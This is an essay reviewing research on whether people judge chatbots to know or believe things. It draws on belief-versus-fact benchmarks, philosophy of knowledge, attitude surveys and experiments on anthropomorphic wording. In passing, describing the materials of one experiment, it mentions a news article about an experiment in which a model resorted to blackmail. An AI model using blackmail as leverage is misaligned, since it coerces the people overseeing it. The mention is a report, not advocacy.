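A good witness separates what she saw from what others told her. Someone who has only read about the Sistine ceiling can do the same by saying "Visitors say it is overwhelming" instead of "It is overwhelming". The first statement is true if visitors do say so, and their writing is excellent evidence that they do. The second suggests that the speaker has been there, and it could be false even if every visitor said it.

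Sebastian Kletzl notes that speakers often leave out phrases like "visitors say". A lecturer on Plato may state a series of claims without repeating "Plato says", and the students understand that she is describing Plato's views. A charitable user might hear a chatbot's "It is overwhelming" the same way. But Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science lesson take the teacher's words as plain fact, and users surely do the same when a chatbot tells them what time the chapel closes. Leaving out "visitors say" also makes it harder to ask which visitors. People who write reviews may not be typical, and someone who spent the whole visit stuck in a crowd might describe the ceiling differently.

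Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions, to test whether models can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 15 models, and a journal article of November 2025 reports results for 24. In one task the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. For example, a user who writes that they believe Michelangelo painted lying down has that belief whether or not he did.

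Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the later results. Models released since May 2024 judged whether claims were true with an average accuracy of 91.1% on true claims and 91.5% on false ones. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge the user's belief when it was false than when it was true, compared with 38.6% for older models. They tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. Falsehood made much less difference to the newer models when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", reducing their accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older ones.

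Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task with 18 wordings on ten open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false claims. That makes sense if the models were checking the claim itself. Someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken, and a model that notices the mistake may say "no" when asked whether the person doubts it.

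The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Another model sorted a sample of the answers by type of reasoning, and in 42.9% of them the reasoning mainly checked the claim. On false claims, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives the models' average accuracy on false claims.

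| The user's wording | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another one. This explains much of the failure but probably not all of it. Even when told not to check facts, the models got about a fifth of the false beliefs in the first row wrong. The last row is also puzzling, because requiring the models to check facts lowered accuracy, although checking should help when the user is right to doubt. Nguyen and Salim also reduced each model's attention to the claim while it answered. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, and became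 only slightly worse at judging whether the claims were true. The other nine models improved little or not at all. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

A system that merely repeated what people told it would have done very well on this test, which only required repeating the user's statement. The models failed because they compared the statement with what they had stored about the world. Making this comparison was a mistake on the test, but it is also part of what the tourist does when a guide tells her something new.

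KaBLE can't show whether a model would distinguish between the two sentences about the ceiling, because all its claims are clearly true or clearly false. There is no agreed fact that a model could check to decide whether the ceiling is overwhelming. A model trained only on text has no evidence about this except what visitors say.

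## How people come to judge that a machine knows

A tourist in Rome asks a chatbot when the Vatican Museums stop admitting visitors and what she has to wear. It answers both questions, and she tells her husband to ask it about the queue because "it knows everything". Like almost everyone who says such things, she hasn't first worked out whether a neural network can have beliefs or what would justify them. Philosophers and psychologists have several accounts of why people say "know" so readily, and some of these accounts make different predictions about chatbots.

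### Predicting what it will do

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed around them. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing's parts will cause it to do. Someone who takes the design stance asks what the thing is for, and predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven because she set it to seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance credits the thing with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. People take this stance against a chess computer when they move a queen because "it has seen the fork".

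The physical stance doesn't work for a chatbot, since nobody can do calculations with billions of weights in their head, and the design stance gives little idea of which words will come next. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that one can predict a chatbot's answers by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. If the tourist asks in Italian what to wear, she can expect an answer in Italian that mentions covered shoulders. To predict this, she has to suppose that the chatbot knows the dress code.

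Jerry Fodor thought that we can predict people's behavior so well from their beliefs and desires because these really exist in their brains. A similar argument might show that chatbots have beliefs too. Dennett doesn't need this argument because, as an interpretationist, he thinks successful predictions are enough for something to count as having beliefs.

If people talk about chatbots from the intentional stance, we would expect them to attribute false beliefs to chatbots as readily as knowledge. When a chatbot wrongly says that Michelangelo painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling lying down, a user would say that it *thinks* he did, and would expect it to mention his sore back too. We would also expect people to find such talk less useful where it predicts badly, as when a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son.

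### Finding someone to ask

Edward Craig's distinction between informants and indicators comes from his book *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), in which he asks what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagined a simple community whose members depend on each other for information. A woman in a tree can see whether a leopard is near, and the people on the ground want to know whom to ask. They would benefit from a word for somebody who is likely to be right about the matter and whom they can recognise as such. Craig proposed that "knows" grew out of a word like that.

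This explains why people who say "she knows" are recommending her as someone to ask as well as describing her state of mind. It may also explain why a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge, because a lucky guesser can't be relied on the next time.

On Craig's account, the word "know" serves to pick out good informants, and a fluent, usually accurate chatbot looks very much like one. If he is right, people should say that it knows about subjects on which it has given them good answers, and stop when its answers prove unreliable. They shouldn't much care whether it has ever felt anything. His account also suggests that they could go wrong by relying on signs that work for people. A prompt, detailed and well-phrased answer is some sign that a person has studied the subject, but a language model can produce one about a chapel that doesn't exist.

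### Knowledge before belief

*Knowledge before Belief*, by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, reviews a large body of evidence that people don't first judge that someone believes a claim before judging that she knows it. One might expect them to, because the classical definition treats knowledge as belief plus other things. Apes and monkeys keep track of what others know but apparently not of what they believe. Twelve-month-old babies point at things more when the adult with them is likely to tell them something new, long before children can reason well about false beliefs.

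Adults show the same order when they are in a hurry. In one experiment, participants read about a character and answered as fast as they could whether he "knows" something or whether he "thinks" it. They were quicker with "knows", whether the right answer was yes or no. French speakers were also quicker with "knows", even though the French word for "thinks" is more common. If people had to decide first whether he believed it, "knows" should have taken longer.

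People will even say that someone knows a fact without believing it. In a study by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel, participants read about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam but panics at the last question. She feels she is only guessing, but correctly writes that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. The vast majority of participants said Kate knew the date, but only a small minority said she believed it.

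Phillips and colleagues think, with Craig, that the basic function of the concept of knowledge is to help people learn from each other. English grammar fits this idea, since we can say that someone knows *where* the ball is even when we have no idea ourselves, but we can't say that she "believes where" it is. The tourist who asks the chatbot about the queue doesn't know the answer herself either. If Phillips and colleagues are right, she can judge that the chatbot knows without considering whether it believes anything, and "It knows, but it doesn't believe anything" need not sound contradictory to her.

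Their critics include Rakoczy and Proft (2022), who in *Knowledge before belief ascription?* accept the claim only for some types of knowledge, and Bender and Gatewood, whose title, *Knowledge is belief*, states their view. The case of Kate is also in dispute. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that "believe" has two senses. On their account, Kate doesn't believe the date in the sense of consciously endorsing it, but she does in the sense that the information is still in her memory and guides what she writes. When they reworded the questions to ask about belief in this second sense, most people's answers again fitted the view that whoever knows something believes it. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, instead explain the original result by proposing that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent.

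These two explanations have different implications for chatbots. Rose and Schaffer's suggests that people would say that a chatbot has beliefs if someone asked them about the information it has stored. Murray and colleagues' suggests that people would not say so as long as they doubted that a chatbot assents to anything.

### ELIZA and its successors

People have credited chatbots with minds since ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum chose a therapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist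 has never heard of boats.

Joseph Weizenbaum found people's reactions to his chatbot ELIZA disturbing. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Other users insisted that the program understood them.

ELIZA had no facts to offer, so Craig's account gives no reason to call it knowledgeable, and Weizenbaum's stories are mostly about people who felt that it understood *them*. Similarly, a Google engineer announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, his reason was its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. LaMDA could also answer factual questions, but that ability wasn't what convinced him.

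Stories like these show that a program can have this effect on some people, including people who know how it works, but not how common the effect is.

### What surveys ask

Researchers have rarely asked the public directly whether a chatbot knows something. The survey described earlier, which covered whether language models know anything, sampled only philosophers and computer scientists. Studies of ordinary users usually include "knowing" in a long list of mental abilities and report an average across a group of those abilities, so it is still unclear how many people would agree that ChatGPT knows who painted the Sistine ceiling.

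Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed 410 US adults in July and August 2024. Respondents rated how capable they thought ChatGPT was of each of twenty mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as knowing, memory and reasoning, and 12 for the other ten, such as happiness, fear and guilt. A statistical analysis of which ratings rose and fell together confirmed that people treated the two groups as different kinds of ability.

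The participants also rated whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, from 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has"), and 57% chose a number above 1. In a July 2023 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming that used the same scale, the figure was 67%, which got a lot of attention. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, said in its release on that survey that such attitudes should be a key consideration in designing and regulating AI.

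Both figures are less dramatic than they sound, because they count everyone who chose anything above the lowest possible number, even 2. Half the participants in 2024 chose 6 or less, and the average was 21.5, down from 25.6 the year before. The drop may reflect differences between the samples rather than a change of mind. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* misleadingly describes such results as high attributions of consciousness. Most people seem to think it extremely unlikely, but not impossible, that ChatGPT feels anything.

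The figures also have little to do with whether people think chatbots know things. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey about conversations with language models, in which a model's self-reflection or expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. This fits the stories about ELIZA and LaMDA.

### Knowing without believing

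In November 2024, Chen and colleagues asked 470 US adults to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Some participants had first watched a short video about the models. The researchers then grouped the capacities that people rated similarly. "Knowing things" was grouped with remembering things, reasoning and doing computations, and the average rating for this group was 4.6. "Holding beliefs" was in a different group, along with feelings, intentions, free will and self-awareness, where the average was 1.75.

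A second study, with 604 people in August 2025, used five capacities from each group. The five that included knowing had an average rating of 5.2, and the five that included believing averaged 2.2. The researchers published only group averages, so the exact gap between knowing and believing is unclear, but it must be large if both are even roughly typical of their groups.

This split between knowledge and belief is roughly what one would expect from Phillips and colleagues' work, and it fits Murray's idea that belief requires assent. It seems to count against the intentional stance as an account of how ordinary people think about chatbots, because people taking that stance would attribute beliefs and knowledge together. But the wording may exaggerate the split, because "holding beliefs" can suggest having convictions, as a religious person or a socialist does. Rose and Schaffer's experiments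 give some reason to expect that more people would have agreed that a language model *thinks* Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### Signs of a good informant

If people use "knows" to identify good informants, those who rate a chatbot's knowledge highly should be more willing to trust its answers. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested something close to this. Their participants answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, saw what they took to be ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence, a group of traits that included knowing, switched more often, while those who rated it higher on emotions switched slightly less often. The latter may have thought that a machine with feelings would be less reliable about populations, but the study shows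 only that the ratings and choices were correlated.

The researchers had taken the advice they presented as ChatGPT's from earlier participants. It was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. These people's ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice they had each received. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

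Chen and colleagues found much the same in their second study. Participants answered eight hard questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants noticed the contradictions and agreed with those answers 62% of the time, compared with 85% for consistent answers. They didn't notice the errors, and if anything agreed with Theta more when it was wrong. Using Theta lowered ratings of language models' cognitive abilities in two of the four groups of participants, but there was no reliable drop overall.

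A community that depended on the woman in the tree would soon find out if she was wrong about leopards, but someone who asks a chatbot for the population of Colombia may never learn whether the answer was right. The user therefore has to judge the chatbot by other signs, such as how confident its answer sounds.

Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, in *Justified True Belief revisited*, measured how much confidence matters when the knower is a person. They gave 1,295 US adults short descriptions of a man called Steve and asked, for example, whether Steve knows that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change. They varied whether the claim was true, how good Steve's evidence was, and whether he was confident or uncertain. Making Steve uncertain lowered the share who said he knew by about 42 percentage points. Making the claim false lowered it by about 18, and the quality of his evidence changed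 it by at most 5. When Steve was confident, more than half of the participants said he knew things that the description stated were false.

This seems to conflict with the answers about Kate, who had no confidence at all. But Kate retrieves the right answer from what she has studied, while Steve never has to answer anything. When people can't see what someone can do, they may judge by confidence instead.

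People also seem to assume that machines are confident. In Colombatto and Fleming's *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants watched an agent pick which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident it seemed. Some choices supposedly came from another person and others from a robot or an algorithm, but the researchers generated them all in the same way, with the same accuracy and pauses. Across seven experiments with between 52 and 113 participants each, people judged the machine to be more confident than the person. The difference also appeared in a general knowledge quiz, and was smaller when the task was to name emotions. In the last experiment, changing participants' beliefs about the agents' ability also changed their judgments of confidence.

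Together, these findings suggest how people could overrate what chatbots know. They expect a machine to be good at facts, so they see it as sure of itself, and they take that confidence as a sign that it knows. No single experiment has tested the whole chain, and Steve is a person, not a chatbot. How a chatbot phrases its answers also matters.

### Competent but not human-like

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. The 115 participants, most of them students in Los Angeles, had more than 2,000 short exchanges in total with chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, moderate or maximal level, in all nine combinations. After every two exchanges, the participant rated the chatbot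 on several scales from 1 to 7.

| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on seeming human-like | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.3 |

Nearly all the gain in trust came as the chatbot went from minimal to moderate competence, so people may mainly have been reacting to a chatbot that was obviously bad at its job. Warmth made a chatbot seem more human and made people trust it a little more.

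The other 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. When a chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings, people found it more human-like but didn't trust it more. When it seemed to understand what the user was feeling, people found it more human-like and also trusted it more.

This suggests that people can consider a machine competent without seeing it as human-like, much as they rate ChatGPT high on knowing and low on happiness. If so, telling users that a chatbot isn't a person may do little to make them doubt what it tells them, because their trust doesn't depend on thinking it is one.

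The study had 58 participants, so it could have missed a small effect of competence on how human-like the chatbot seemed. Competence did make participants feel that the chatbot was more similar to them, by about 0.8 points. The study also measured competence and trust, not whether participants thought the chatbot knew anything, and a person can trust a good calculator without thinking that it knows arithmetic.

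### "It knows" as a manner of speaking

Someone may say that a thermostat in the sun thinks the room is hot. Nobody takes this as a claim about the thermostat's mind. The tourist's remark about the chatbot and people's survey answers may not be claims about a machine's mind either.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "inflationists" for those who think that at least some everyday mental descriptions of language models are justified. Their opponents, the deflationists, can accept every result above and still say that people were speaking loosely. They have some evidence for this, since a systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while admitting that the systems have none.

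Dennett himself used the thermostat as an example, and he didn't think there was a sharp line between it and a real believer. They differ in how much we gain by treating them as believers. Anyone who understands how a thermostat switches the heating on can predict it without mentioning what it thinks, but it is very hard to predict what a chatbot will write next without such talk. This is a good reply to the claim that such talk is *mistaken*, but it doesn't settle what the tourist meant.

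In the surveys, people are far less willing to say that chatbots "believe" or "intend" things than that they "know" them. If people applied mental words to chatbots as freely as they do to thermostats and old cars, one would expect them to use all three about as readily, so the difference suggests that they choose "knows" with some care. They might still mean little more by it than "has the information". Speakers also use the word loosely about people. Many of those who said that Steve knew something false presumably meant that he was convinced of it.

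What else people expect of a machine is a better test of what they mean by "it knows" than whether they rely on it, because people rely on thermostats too. Someone who says that the thermostat knows it's cold doesn't expect it to know that the pipes may freeze. If the tourist says that the chatbot knows when the museums close, and then expects it to warn her that an hour won't be enough for the Sistine Chapel, she is treating it more like a person who knows. One could also ask her whether replacing "it knows" with "it usually gets this right" would leave anything out.

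Stories about luck could also help. Some people could read about the chatbot that is right about the ballot drop box only by accident, and others could read the same story about a clerk. If the luck makes both groups less willing to say "knows", and by the same amount, they are probably using one concept for the clerk and the machine. If it matters only for the clerk, people mean less by "knows" when they say it of a chatbot. As Fischer and colleagues note, experiments with such stories have given inconsistent results even when every character is human, so both groups would have to come from the same population.

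## Describing AI as something that knows: how common it is and what it does to readers

Users learn about chatbots partly from journalists, researchers and companies, many of whom write about software as if it had a mind. Critics have objected to this for fifty years because they think readers who are told that a machine "understands" or "knows" something will expect too much of it. Whether they are right depends on how often writers use such words and how the words affect readers.

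### How often writers use mental words

Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched a news database of more than 20 billion words for sentences that pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with a mental verb, such as "needs", "learns", "means" or "understands". Mackiewicz told News From The States that these pairings were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces suggest. Some of the pairings they found may also have nothing to do with minds. For example, a reporter who writes that AI needs a lot of electricity, or that AI means fewer jobs for translators, isn't describing what a machine thinks.

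Other counts also depend on what researchers look for. According to *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, 45.5% of news articles centred on language models present the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% do so in explicitly mental terms. Articles centred on language models made up 9.2% of all AI articles in the sample, so those using explicitly mental terms made up only 0.8%. "ChatGPT knows the law" would presumably count as explicitly mental, while "ChatGPT passes the bar exam" would count only as presenting the technology as an agent.

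Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, found a way to measure human-like description without a list of verbs. They took sentences about a "model", a "system" or an "algorithm", hid that word, and had a language model that fills in gaps estimate which pronouns would fit. The score of a sentence is

A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

where human pronouns include "he" and "she", and non-human ones include "it". A score of 0 means that the two kinds fit equally well, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. One sentence with a high score says that a system "must decide whether to admit" a job or reject it.

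They scored the abstracts of 601,964 papers in computer science and statistics, posted between 2007 and 2023, and of 55,185 papers in computational linguistics. The average score rose over the years in both sets. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. They also scored the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited papers in the first set. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores didn't rise detectably over time.

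These are comparisons, and the typical sentence still describes software as a thing. In a random sample the average score was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". The verbs that best distinguished high-scoring sentences in the abstracts included "learn", "decide", "fool" and "struggle". "Understand" was in the top fifty only for computational linguistics, and "know" and "think" weren't in the top fifty for either set.

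Sentences that critics of human-like language would approve of can also score high. One high-scoring example from the news begins "Large language models don't actually think". The sentence is a warning against treating models as people, but the word "think" still makes a human pronoun more likely.

Writers therefore seem to describe AI as *doing* things much more often than they say that it knows things. Critics object to both.

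### The case for other words

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott named this problem "wishful mnemonics". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" instead, and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

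McDermott didn't object to all descriptive names. TurnTrout's *Danger of suggestive terminology* quotes him at greater length, saying that programmers find it "liberating and enlightening" to name parts of ordinary programs after their purposes. The difference may be that anyone can check whether a routine called SORT has put a list in order, but there is no agreed way to check whether a program understands.

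Researchers also name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces some inflated headlines to this habit, including "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The computers had beaten people on one test whose description included the word "reading".

Bender is the linguist who, with Alexander Koller, imagined the octopus on the cable. In February 2026, she, Nanna Inie and Peter Zukerman proposed in the journal *First Monday* replacing human-like terms for AI with more accurate ones. In a shorter article the month before, Bender and Inie object to three kinds of wording. Words such as "understands" and "reasoning" attribute thought to a system. Even "ignores" does this, because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. Phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students" make the system the one that acts, which they think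 draws attention away from the people who build and use it. Words such as "asked", "told" and "lied" suggest that the system means to communicate.

Bender has also complained that "hallucination" suggests a machine that perceives things. The word may also lead readers to suppose that a model's true statements come from looking at the world, since people who hallucinate usually see what is in front of them the rest of the time.

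Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system for, and its inputs and outputs. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, avoid the term "AI" because it doesn't refer to any one set of technologies. Glessmer (2026), who writes about teaching, has decided to stop saying "AI tools" because companies sell these systems for profit. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, take no side on whether people should use anthropomorphic language, but they needed plain substitutes for it in an experiment.

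| Usual wording | Substitute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good at this | The model is good for this | Bender and Inie |
| AI | Probabilistic automation | Inie and colleagues |
| AI tools | AI products | Glessmer |
| The model struggles with this | The model's performance is poor here | Cheng and colleagues |
| The model thinks about the problem | The model processes the problem | Hou and colleagues |
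| The model answers | The model outputs an answer | Hou and colleagues |

Bender and Inie say that describing AI as something that knows leads people to trust systems too much and lets developers escape blame when something goes wrong. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) add in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that it helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

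To show that words matter, Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "machine learning". The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may think these terms refer to different machines. A better test would describe the same machine in two ways.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, more modestly recommends that writers not move from how well a system performs to claims about its mind, human-like or otherwise, without adequate evidence. Someone who thinks that models know things can accept this and still argue about whether the evidence is adequate.

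### What the substitutes leave out

The blogger Stephen Downes doubts that the new wording achieves much. He supposes that Bender and Inie would call an AI "good for" translating Harlequin romances instead of "good at" it, and he sees little difference.

The change can matter, though not in a way that supports Bender and Inie. "Good for" describes what people use a model to do, but models also do things nobody is using them to do. When a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it makes up a court case, the lawyer isn't using it to make up cases. A vocabulary based on uses has trouble describing such failures, which are the ones readers most need to hear about.

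Mental words are also often the shortest way to say something true and useful. If a journalist writes that a chatbot "thinks the museum closes at six", readers can infer that it will give the same answer when the question is reworded or asked in Italian, and that it will probably suggest arriving by four. Without "thinks", the journalist has to list these predictions or describe patterns of network activity that mean nothing to most readers. This is Dennett's defence of the intentional stance applied to journalism, and it works only where the predictions come true. For example, "The model knows who Tom Cruise's mother is" may lead readers to expect that the model can also name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, which it may be unable to do.

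Mechanical words also create false expectations. If a chatbot "retrieves" a fact, readers might expect an exact copy of a stored document, but a model that answers from its weights has no document to copy. If it "calculates" the closing time, they might trust it as they would a pocket calculator. "It only predicts the next word" suggests that the model can't do anything else. "Outputs" is safer, but it applies both to a date the model has stored and to one it has made up, and readers want to know which they are getting.

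Cheng and colleagues see a further difficulty, which they call a "double bind". They want researchers to use fewer human-like words, but developers build chatbots for people to talk to. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, users could often get better answers from a model by telling it to think step by step, and it would be hard to teach that technique without the word "think". They also note that human-like description can help people learn about unfamiliar things and make technology easier to understand for those who know little about it.

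Bender and Inie predict that people who read that a system "understands" will trust it too much, while a defender of mental words predicts that readers will mostly take them in the intended sense.

### Eight pages in two versions

Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with English as their main language and no background in computer science. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, either about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

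The researchers had edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain version. The human-like version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems are "smart engines" in the human-like version and sets of algorithms that companies use in the plain one. A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including one on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and one on an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail.

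Hou and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 participants, 97 of them in the group that read about dangers. Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The answers gave thirteen measures, some of which overlapped.

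An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF₀₁ = p(results | no effect) / p(results | some effect)

A value of 5 means that the results were five times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. By convention, values between ⅓ and 3 are inconclusive, values from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence for no effect, and values above 10 are strong evidence.

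With the two technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen measures favoured no effect, with values from 3.8 to 9.2. The exception was whether AI will be as good as human teachers in ten to twenty years, which had an inconclusive value of 1.8. Ten measures favoured no effect for recommendation systems alone, and seven did for language models alone, where the rest were inconclusive.

A single session of reading the alarming articles shifted people's opinions on two questions. Their view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the results were about 147,000 times as probable if the articles had an effect as if they had none. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while it rose slightly in the other four groups. The choice between human-like and plain wording made no detectable difference on either question, with Bayes factors of about 8 in favor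 of no effect.

The other measures are less informative, because the alarming articles didn't clearly shift them either. If a text about blackmail and catastrophe doesn't change who people blame for a chatbot's mistakes, a change of verbs is unlikely to. The results on losing control are unclear because Hou and colleagues asked different, more extreme questions after the reading, such as whether people might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points after the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the others. The alarming articles probably did make people more worried, though the before-and-after comparison couldn't show it.

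The result on responsibility is still relevant to one of Bender and Inie's main worries. The plain articles about recommendation systems repeatedly mention the companies that use them, while the human-like articles describe the systems as the ones acting. But readers of the two versions assigned developers about the same share of the blame.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed that a small but meaningful effect would be about an eighth of the width of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they reran the analysis for each technology with half that size, the results favoured no effect on only two of the thirteen measures for language models and three for recommendation systems, and the rest were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against effects of half a point but much weaker evidence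 against effects of a tenth of a point, which could still matter if millions of people read the same wording.

Before and after reading, the participants also described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases they used. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that people used more of these phrases after reading the alarming articles. Among those who read the other articles about language models, there was strong evidence of no difference between the two versions, and the results for articles about recommendation systems were inconclusive. So a single text can make people describe AI in more human-like terms, but there is little evidence that human-like wording in the text causes this.

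### Products, cars and videos

Two earlier experiments used much shorter descriptions. Inie and colleagues wrote pitches of under 80 words for 16 imaginary products, such as a language tutor and a self-driving lorry. They showed 954 people the products in eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. People then said which product they would trust for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

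Participants chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time on each question, which isn't reliably different from 50%. "Better output" meant more correct or more helpful output, so this is the closest anyone has come to testing whether wording changes how accurate people expect a system to be.

The one hint of an effect came in the first of two rounds, when people preferred products whose descriptions used words like "know", "believe" and "decide", by 56.5% to 43.5% on the question of trust. In the second round, the researchers moved these words to other products and the preference disappeared. The original products were a personal assistant and a recommender, and people still tended to trust them more in that round when their descriptions used a different kind of human-like language. This suggests something about those products makes human-like wording more appealing.

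The design made small effects hard to see, because the two products in each pair did different things. Many people chose based on which would do less damage if it failed. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people."

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, with little else changed, and then asked them about AI that helps people drive. The label made no detectable difference to whom people blamed in three scenarios, how confident they would feel using the system, or how competent they thought it was. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more inclined to say that such systems care about our well-being. They also thought the systems would be easier to learn to use, though that difference only just reached significance and was one of eight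 comparisons.

The effect on caring is better supported, but the label may not have caused it. The text about trustworthy AI said that such systems should care about ethical norms, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read.

The description made more difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments on what mental capacities people attribute to language models. Some participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, as tools or as companions, and others watched no video. Those who watched the companion video gave the models' cognitive capacities, which included "knowing things", an average rating of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the other groups. A second experiment nine months later found a similar pattern.

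The companion video did not make people trust the models more, although it should have if people trust whatever they think knows things. Chen and colleagues found that people who had seen the tool video trusted the models' answers more (4.8 out of 7) than those who had seen the companion video (4.3). When participants later answered factual questions with help from the invented system Theta, they agreed with it about 75% of the time whichever video they had watched. Participants were somewhat more careful after the machine video when Theta contradicted itself, agreeing with it 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all groups.

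The videos differed in content as well as wording. The companion video told people that models could be social partners with intentions, whereas Hou's two versions were meant to make the same claims in different words. Together, the experiments suggest that readers respond much more to what a text says about AI than to its choice of verbs.

### What the experiments didn't ask

None of the experiments on wording included a question about whether the system *knows* anything. Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, blame and society, and a reader could decide that chatbots know a great deal without changing their views on any of these. Inie and colleagues asked which of two products would give better output, but not how often either would be right.

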